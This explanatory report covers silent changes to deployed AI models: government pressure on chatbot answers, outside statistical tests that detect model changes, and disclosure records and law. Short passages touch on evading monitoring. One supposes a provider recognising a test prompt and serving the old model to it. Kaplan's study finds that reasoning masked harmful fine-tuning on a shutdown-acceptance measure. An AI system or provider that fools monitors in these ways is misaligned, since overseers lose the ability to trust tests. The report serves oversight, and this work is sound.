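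On June 26 Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so some programmers would now get answers from Opus 4.8 more often.

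The order's legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on export regulations, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. The department can impose such a restriction on a single company with a letter that takes effect immediately. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, and it is far from clear that using the model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also calls the regulations a strained fit.

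Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. As of October, the government had not published its framework for advanced models. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was therefore unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

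In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner warns that if the government can hold back a release in secret, it could also secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. He cites the administration's order against "woke AI" and its attempts to punish critics as reasons for concern, but he doesn't give an example of such a demand. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require public disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

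### Governments that wanted different answers

In February 2024, India's government publicly objected to how Google's Gemini answered a journalist who asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister responsible for information technology, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke Indian law, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024). While his ministry was still preparing a formal notice, Google said it had "worked quickly to address this issue", according to The Siasat Daily's *Google AI’s ‘fascist’ response on PM Modi draws Centre’s ire*. In March, with an election coming, the government advised AI platforms to make sure their systems permitted no bias and did not threaten the electoral process.

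Google's statement doesn't explain what the company changed. It could have corrected a careless answer, blocked questions about Modi, or softened the model's treatment of politicians in general. These changes would affect Indian voters very differently, and an outsider who saw only the new answer could not easily tell which one Google had made.

Other demands have concerned harm to particular people. Fortune (2026) reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 because its controls were not stopping fake pornographic images, especially of women and children. xAI had already limited image generation to paying users. It then promised the Philippines a version for the local market with a "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to an AFP report in The News International. All three countries restored access after the company promised further safeguards. The governments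 had a strong case because the people in the images had not agreed to appear in them.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, a company chaired by the president's brother. This version would suit the local dialect and might restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version in the country, with notices where local law restricted an answer.

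OpenAI published its policy on such versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the same day. The company promises that ChatGPT will tell users, in each answer, what type of information it has left out for legal reasons and why, and will mark anything added. Local versions may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI applies that rule to the government version, it can't give the UAE everything the country reportedly hoped for. But the promises cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not apply to a version built for a government.

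### Whose decision it is

Someone has to decide how a chatbot behaves. Even Unprompted Grok reflects choices about training data and reward signals, and its resemblance to ChatGPT and Gemini doesn't prove that any of them is neutral. Newspaper owners have long set their papers' editorial line, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. By this argument, Musk is likewise entitled to a chatbot that treats the press as unreliable.

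xAI made a legal version of this argument in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The law would require developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. It said the law would force it to alter training data and system prompts to suit the state's views on fairness and race. It cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case in which the Supreme Court treated social networks' choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes.

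Even if xAI's argument is right, it limits only what the state can demand and leaves open what the company owes its users. Newspaper readers can see the whole paper, compare it with yesterday's, and know that other people are reading the same text, while someone who asks Grok a question sees only one answer. xAI also advertises "political neutrality", so users can't consent to Grok following a political line.

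Disclosure is an imperfect remedy because most people would never read a list of prompt changes, but the few who did could warn others, as reporters did after the edit of July 6, 2025. Disclosure helps less when people see a @grok reply in someone else's conversation and never chose to use the bot.

A company can also defend an editorial line more easily on questions of value than on questions of fact. It can reasonably tell its model to favor low taxes if it discloses this, but disclosing an instruction to distrust the media would not excuse a false statement about who commits political violence.

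A company has good reason to change a model when a government lawfully orders it to, because it has a duty to obey the law. Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's letter while objecting publicly. But governments often get what they want without an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request, and Google acted on Gemini before the Indian notice was ready. Google later removed its Gemma model from one of its services after a US senator complained. A company can challenge an order in court, but if it agrees to a request, courts and users may never learn of it.

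Disclosure would resolve some of these cases much better than others.

| Case | What disclosure could settle | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's fixes to Grok | Whether xAI set a political line, and when | Whether the answers are accurate |
| Grok's web app in November 2025 | Whether the prompt, the router or the model changed | Whether xAI should have caught the effect |
| The June 2026 order | How dangerous the Amazon method was | Whether export law applies, and who should decide |
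| Gemini's answer about Modi | What the ministry asked for and what Google did | Whether a government should influence answers about its leader |
| Grok's sexualized images | Which safeguards xAI added | Whether they protect the people in the images |
| ChatGPT for the UAE | What OpenAI left out or added | Whether it should serve a government's political aims |

The Grok web app is the easiest case, because xAI could have explained the shift in a dated note of two or three sentences with almost no effort. The UAE version is harder, even if OpenAI keeps its promise to mark omissions. A notice works when a filter removes a particular passage. But if post-training makes a model slightly more respectful of a monarchy in thousands of answers, no single passage is missing, and there is no obvious place for a notice.

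An owner's views can also influence a model without an order, as when Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts. Publishing the whole system prompt would not have revealed this behavior, because the model was not instructed to do it.

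## Detecting undisclosed changes from outside

Users noticed within days that GPT-4o had started to flatter them, and within hours that Grok kept bringing up South Africa. Most changes to a model are harder to spot. A business that uses a model through an API can't inspect the model and sees only its answers. If this week's answers seem worse than last week's, the provider may have changed something. But the business may also have asked harder questions or had bad luck, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

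*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a standard statistical problem. A user can't see the probability of each possible answer to a set of prompts, but can collect samples of last week's answers and this week's. The user assumes that the probabilities are the same in both weeks and works out how often chance alone would produce samples at least as different as the ones collected. If that would happen very rarely, the user concludes that something has changed. The same test can compare a hosting company's version of an open-weight model with the weights the developer published.

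### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Public interest in the problem dates largely from the summer of 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had labeled the snapshots, so it was already known that they differed, and the paper examined what the update had changed.

The 2023 paper "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

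All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100 percent by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without being able to tell a prime from any other number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's default answer had changed, and the original test made this look like a lost ability.

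Chen's team revised the study that October, using 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent for the March version to 51.1 percent for the June version, close to the 50 percent that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The March version had evidently done more than guess. If it still recognized about 98 percent of the primes, it must have correctly identified about 70 percent of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor may have seen so little skill because they left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easy ones. The June version had therefore lost some ability to tell primes from composites, though much less than the first figures suggested.

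Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behavior, what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in the first stage of training, which is very expensive and which companies don't repeat for an update. Post-training is cheaper and more frequent, and it can change behavior a great deal while leaving capabilities mostly intact.

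In the study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70 percent of the June programs passed, compared with 52 percent in March. The update would have helped someone copying code from a chat window but broken a business's software that ran the model's output directly.

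A customer in that position gains little from knowing that the capability is still there. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that most of its measurements had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

The revised study also measured how much answers vary between runs of the same version, which gives a baseline for judging changes between versions. In June, GPT-3.5 answered 27 percent of the questions in an opinion survey differently than it had in March. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8 percent of the March version's answers and 7.0 percent of the June version's differed between runs. Random variation therefore explained only a small part of the shift.

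### Comparing samples of text

Testing a model on questions with known answers is expensive, and it can miss a change that leaves the score the same. Gao and colleagues instead compare the text the model produces. In their main test, they give a model 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and collect about ten continuations of each. They line up the continuations and count the positions at which they match. If the distribution of the model's outputs has not changed, a continuation from last week should match one from this week about as often as it matches another from last week.

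In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine hosting companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, Azure and Deepinfra passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

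The researchers also found that training a model on computer code changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. Because training in one area affects answers in others, a tester can detect many changes without guessing their subject.

It is less clear how well the test detects small changes. Gao and colleagues report that it typically detected about 77 percent of cases across a range of alterations. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it on smaller models that a host had quantized to save memory. They found that it usually detected only about 5 percent of cases, which is no better than chance because a test with the usual threshold raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. They also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software.

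### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token along with the text, usually as logarithms. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these numbers to detect changes. They send the prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates.

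The numbers returned for each token vary slightly even when the model stays the same. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the mix affects how it rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different processors. The tester therefore averages repeated readings for each token.

Suppose the API returns values for just two tokens, A and B:

| First token of the reply | Average last week | Average this week | Absolute difference |
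|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 (82%) | −0.26 (77%) | 0.06 |
| B | −1.90 (15%) | −1.70 (18%) | 0.20 |

The test statistic S is the mean of the absolute differences:

S = (0.06 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.13

With more tokens, the tester averages the differences. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 candidates, depending on the provider, so a token may be missing from some readings. In that case the tester gives it the lowest value in the reading, since its true value can't be higher.

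Whether 0.13 is a large difference depends on how noisy the readings are. The tester can check with a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the noise follows a particular distribution. Suppose there are ten readings from each week. A computer shuffles all 20, splits them into two groups of ten, and calculates S for the two groups. It repeats this 1,000 times. If nothing changed between the weeks, it shouldn't matter which week a reading came from, so many of the shuffles should produce an S of 0.13 or more. If only 8 do, the p-value is 0.008, and the tester can be fairly confident that something changed. If 300 do, ordinary noise is enough to explain the difference.

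The test can't produce a small p-value from too few readings. With three from each week, there are only 20 ways to divide the six readings into two groups of three, and swapping the two weeks gives the same S. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2 in 20, or 0.1, however large the change.

Log probabilities contain much more information than text. In the example, token A's probability fell from 82 to 77 percent. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 1,100 replies from each week for an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

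To test the method, Chauvin's team made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They trained some a little further, deleted some of the weights in others, or added random noise. They then compared three methods using the AUC, which measures how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones. The AUC is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison that involves a changed model than to one that doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

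| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

At GPT-4.1 prices, the 14 cents pays for one reading an hour, so a tester who wants ten readings must wait ten hours or spend a little more. The method's advantage over the quiz is much clearer in cost than in accuracy, because the uncertainty ranges of their AUC scores overlap.

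The new method was the best at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas the quiz needed a sixteenth to be deleted and Gao and colleagues' test needed half. It could also often detect a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources, because LoRA changes the model far less at each step.

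### Suspected changes on commercial APIs

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They needed a strict threshold because a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, run 24 times a day on each endpoint, would produce about 227 false alarms daily. They compared each day's readings with the day before's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the example above would not have met this threshold, so the researchers probably missed many smaller changes.

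They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these may be duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models. The published weights of such a model never change, but a customer who uses it through a host also depends on the host's software, settings and precision, all of which the host can alter.

Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains some but not all of the imbalance. Together, OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes, the only ones to closed models, in about 11 years of combined monitoring. The other seven providers had 34 changes in about 32 years, roughly four times the rate. None of the changes were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that the company mostly kept its promise of stable snapshots, as far as this test could detect.

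The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases remain unconfirmed. At least one, on a model hosted by Chutes, was probably just a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text, because the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

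Few providers allow this kind of monitoring. The team tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, and only 23 percent of those that responded returned log probabilities. A provider can also make the test more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output. There is no evidence that it did this to stop monitoring, and requests with a lower limit still worked on OpenAI's own API. Even if a tester had to pay for all 16 tokens, hourly readings would cost only about $1.70 a year.

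### Detecting changes from text alone

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for what they call border inputs to APIs that return only text. These are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost exactly equal probability.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has computed. Lower temperatures favor the leading token, and near zero the model picks it practically every time. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and the provider then changes the model so slightly that one leads by 0.01 in the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. The leading token's chance of selection is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/T)), where T is the temperature:

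| Temperature | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

When a prompt leaves two tokens almost equally likely, detecting a small change in their probabilities at normal temperatures takes a huge number of samples. At a temperature near zero, the same change makes a model that used to alternate between two replies give the same one every time. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is already well ahead, a low temperature hides small changes.

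Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but computers round the scores, and server noise can change the outcome of a near-tie. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one reply. The researchers found at least one border input for 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they tried.

The tester then collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later checks the model with three new replies to each. A single input is not enough because, if two tokens are equally likely, all three new replies will agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about 1 in 1,000.

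On altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one from a public record, Together AI's changelog, which showed that on January 29, 2026, the company had started sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. This is good evidence that the method works on a live service. It also shows that a change detected from outside may have been disclosed, so the tester has to check what the provider disclosed, which is the subject of Abraham and Bucknall's research.

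Border inputs don't work on a reasoning model whose reasoning is hidden, because the method needs the first word the model produces, and that word is part of the reasoning. Amazon's service hides the reasoning of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, so the researchers couldn't test them there.

A simpler text-only test is meant for customers of resellers, who may pay for one model and get a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick an item from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models pick some items more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. With five such questions and 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, the test usually detected when one of 16 models had replaced another. It can also suggest which model the reseller is using, if the tester has already sampled that model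 elsewhere.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. Moving a model to new processors may alter its log probabilities without any effect a user would notice. Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or settings could trigger their alarm even though the model stayed the same. A customer who relies on this evidence alone to accuse a provider of swapping models may well be wrong.

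Changes to hardware and software can still do harm. Chauvin's team cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect from averages. If the shift in the two-token example had affected only 16 percent of requests, S would have been about 0.02 instead of 0.13.

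The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. P = Q means that the answers to every prompt have the same distribution, but the cheapest test tries only the letter "x". That is enough to detect most changes to the weights, which affect nearly everything the model does, but not a filter or router that acts only on certain subjects. A monitor that sent only "x" would presumably have missed the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A dishonest provider could also recognize the test prompt and answer it with the old model, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

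The direction of a change matters most to users, but S can't show it. The differences are absolute values, so a safer model and a more dangerous one can produce the same number. To learn whether the model became safer or more dangerous, someone has to ask it relevant questions and judge the answers.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tries to make this second step as rigorous as the first. Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share of it that was subtly harmful. A judge model then rated their answers to questions on other subjects, such as whether they would accept being switched off. Before interpreting any difference, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differed by chance. The method could then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage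 points. When a test finds no change, the method also gives an upper limit on how large an undetected change could be, which most studies of this kind leave out.

One of the two models reasons before it answers, and this reasoning masked the effects of harmful training. Even when three-quarters of the advice in its training data was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning without changing the weights, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan had deliberately altered these small models, so commercial ones may behave differently. But providers do change how long their models reason, as OpenAI did by accident in January 2026. A model that passes a safety test at one setting could fail it at another without any change to its weights.

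Cheap and expensive tests therefore work best together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running theirs constantly and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. The investigators would need answers from before the change for comparison, and they can't collect these afterwards unless the provider still offers the old version. Anyone who relies on a model should save its answers to a fixed set of questions while it is working well.

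### Why chat apps are harder to test

Chat apps don't return log probabilities or let users set the temperature, so neither of the methods from Chauvin's group works there. A tester has to compare ordinary answers instead, which is slow to do through an app.

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues wrote software that operates ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites. To respect the companies' limits, they sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the 250 requests in Miao and colleagues' test would take about five hours. The apps' terms of service may also forbid automated use, even for research.

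Testing the API is no substitute for testing the apps. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to both and found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The gap varied widely and was 19 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking on one test of common sense. The researchers tried to reproduce the apps' behavior by adding leaked system prompts to their API requests, but this barely reduced the gap. The remaining gap presumably comes from parts of the apps that outsiders can't see, or from different versions of the models.

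The apps' answers were also less consistent than the API's. When the researchers repeated a question, GPT-5.4 Thinking got the same result, right or wrong, 96.5 percent of the time through the API and 90.9 percent of the time in ChatGPT. Because of this extra random variation, a tester needs more questions to detect a change of a given size in the apps, where questions are also hardest to ask.

Some behavior appears only in long conversations, which take even more work to test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT by pasting in messages by hand. Another model wrote the messages, playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, by a measure that included flattery and reinforcing delusions. With GPT-5, the app was somewhat worse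 than the API. OpenAI offers the API model names used in the study so that outsiders can evaluate the models in ChatGPT, but the API results did not match those from the app.

The team also repeated its API test two months later under the same model name, and the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The name was an alias, so OpenAI could point it to a new model. But a researcher who had published the first result would have been describing a system customers no longer used.

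A change can also affect only the app, as the November 2025 shift in Grok's web app did. Someone monitoring only the API would miss such a change.

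## Records and rules for changes to deployed models

Outsiders can test a hosted model and find that its answers have changed, but to learn what the provider changed and why, they depend on its records. Suppose a clinic uses a hosted model to summarize patients' notes, and one week the summaries start leaving out allergies. To hold the provider to account, the clinic would need to know when something changed, which versions it was using before and after, and what the provider edited. It would also want the reason, the results of new tests, and a way to confirm that the system answering its requests is the one in the records.

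Companies already supply most of these things somewhere, though each example has a weakness.

| What an outsider needs | A good example | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the change | OpenAI's dated release notes | OpenAI disclosed its January 2026 cut in thinking time only after reversing it |
| A version name | Anthropic's fixed model IDs | They don't cover the filters and router around the model |
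| The changed text | Anthropic's archive of system prompts | It leaves out the descriptions of tools |
| A reason | Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem on Claude Code | It came after weeks of complaints |
| New test results | OpenAI's evaluation of its October 2025 retraining | OpenAI published it more than three weeks after the update |
| Proof that the served system matches | Content hashes from the hosting company Replicate | Customers have to trust the host's label |

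### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published scores for nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notice and safety reports. Some answers can earn more than one point, so the maximum score is 37. The average was 16.4, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

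All nine companies put a version or date in their model names. Five document names that customers can use to stay on a fixed snapshot, and two list the snapshots that their aliases currently point to. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated. No company lets an outsider trace an API response back to an evaluation of the system that produced it. The researchers tried to disprove each finding of zero companies by searching documentation, archived pages and the appendices of safety reports for a counterexample.

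The totals are less useful than the individual answers. Numerical answers, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, can earn up to three points, while naming the evaluated snapshot earns one. Cohere came second with 22 points even though its terms of use prohibit benchmarking. Its maximum score was lower because it has no consumer chatbot to compare with its API, and its percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

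One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. They would probably agree on whether a changelog exists, but might disagree on whether a vague contract clause prevents testing. The scorecard also covers only what companies make public, so a company with a low score may keep good records internally. Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

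### GPT-5's broken chain of custody

OpenAI documented GPT-5 unusually well, publishing a 40-page system card (a report on the model's safety tests) with scores for several variants. But Abraham and Bucknall found that an auditor could not connect those scores to the model that API customers use.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI calls the models it tested gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. The API uses dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which the card doesn't link to the tested models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so an auditor could make a reasonable guess about which models match, but OpenAI could have stated this in one line.

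When an auditor sends a request to OpenAI's API, OpenAI supplies the model label on the response, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The auditor can't check that the weights, filters and instructions behind that label are the ones OpenAI tested.

The instructions can include text that customers never see. A week after GPT-5's release, Willison asked it for the current date through the API, and it answered correctly, which suggests that OpenAI was adding the date to his request. Another user extracted what seemed to be the rest of a hidden prompt, which set the default level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison thought this text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it. If OpenAI changed the 3 to a 5, many customers would presumably get longer answers from the same snapshot.

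The auditor would also have trouble working out which rules applied. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, so no revision of the policies is linked to the model version the auditor tested.

The remaining option is to rerun the safety tests and compare the scores, but the contract may forbid this. Six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause restricting competing uses, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Such clauses target rivals, but they could also deter academic researchers who can't tell whether the clauses apply to them.

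Anthropic has come closest to a complete chain. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. However, some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't necessarily describe the model Anthropic serves.

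### What a content hash proves

Replicate labels each version of a model with a content hash, and customers can still request old versions by their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one of a model's billions of numbers produces a completely different one. Finding a second file with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible.

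A matching hash is strong proof of a model's version for someone who has the file. An evaluator can publish the hash of an open-weight model with the test results, and anyone who downloads the weights can compute the hash to confirm that they have the tested version.

A hash proves less to a customer who only sends requests to an API. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records a version's hash can later verify that Replicate is serving an identical copy. But the customer sees only the hash that Replicate reports, and must either trust Replicate that the machine answering the request has loaded the file it identifies or run tests like those in the previous section.

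For closed models, hashes would be most useful to an inspector. A company could publish a hash of its weights with each safety report without revealing the weights. A regulator with access to the company's servers could later hash the weights in use and check whether the two hashes matched. The company would also have to hash its system prompt, filters and routing rules, because a hash of the weights would not have detected the three changes to Grok in 2025, which left its weights unchanged.

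A hash also can't show how important a change is. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt changes its hash as completely as adding a paragraph of propaganda.

### Published system prompts

The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed system for outsiders to inspect, because they can read it. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after the unauthorized edit of May 2025. *Make The Prompt Public*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argued that other companies should do the same. Post-training takes weeks or months, so it is poorly suited to what the piece calls "the passing whims of an impulsive CEO". Someone who wants to bias a model quickly will usually edit the prompt instead, and publishing the prompt would expose the edit.

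The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight developers, of which only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. xAI's collection included prompts for Grok's website and the bot on X, as well as the text that xAI adds before API customers' own instructions. OpenAI has not published the equivalent text for GPT-5. Anthropic logs each revision of its chatbot's prompts but leaves out the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

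A dated archive lets users look up changes they might otherwise only suspect. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two deployed models, telling Claude it didn't need to apologize to people who were rude to it. Anyone who thought Claude was less apologetic that week could have found the reason in the archive.

An archive can also show how a company handles a conflict of interest. In August 2026, Willison quoted the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which covers Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 that June to comply with US export controls. Anthropic had objected to the order and might have been tempted to give its own side, but the prompt instructs Claude to confirm that the suspension happened, give a fair account and not offer personal opinions.

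Readers of xAI's collection see less of what the model receives, because the files are templates. In the Grok 3 prompt, for instance, a line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and a passage about memory only if the user has that feature. These conditions are harmless, but xAI may also add instructions in another layer, as it did by accident in July 2025. The public version can also fall behind when staff copy prompts to GitHub by hand.

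xAI's public collection of Grok prompts has probably fallen out of date, so anyone who consulted it in autumn 2026 may have been reading instructions that were no longer in use. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated the prompts on November 18, 2025, although it had updated three other collections that September. Grok's instructions are unlikely to have stayed the same for those ten months. In May 2026, xAI retired several models from its API, including Grok 3 and the original Grok 4, according to a notice that Willison reproduced. Willison also wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products.

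A company could also publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary corporate law covers this, since regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence, and it wants legal protection for employees who report such a lie. It is more concerned that a patient company could train a bias into the weights, which a published prompt would not reveal. So it also wants companies to publish the document describing the values they train into a model, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. Outsiders could then judge the model against that document, though they would still have to test whether the training followed it.

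### Duties under EU and US law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep some of these records. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers must keep their documentation up to date and make it available to businesses that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities. Providers of models that may pose systemic risks must also evaluate those models and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

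Ordinary users get much less information. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they can keep the technical documentation from the public. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, but they don't have to disclose that the AI has changed since the last conversation.

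The Act uses the term "substantial modification" for certain changes to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Roughly, it means a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its purpose. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

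A business that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the modification would need more than 3.3 × 10²⁵, over three times the amount at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

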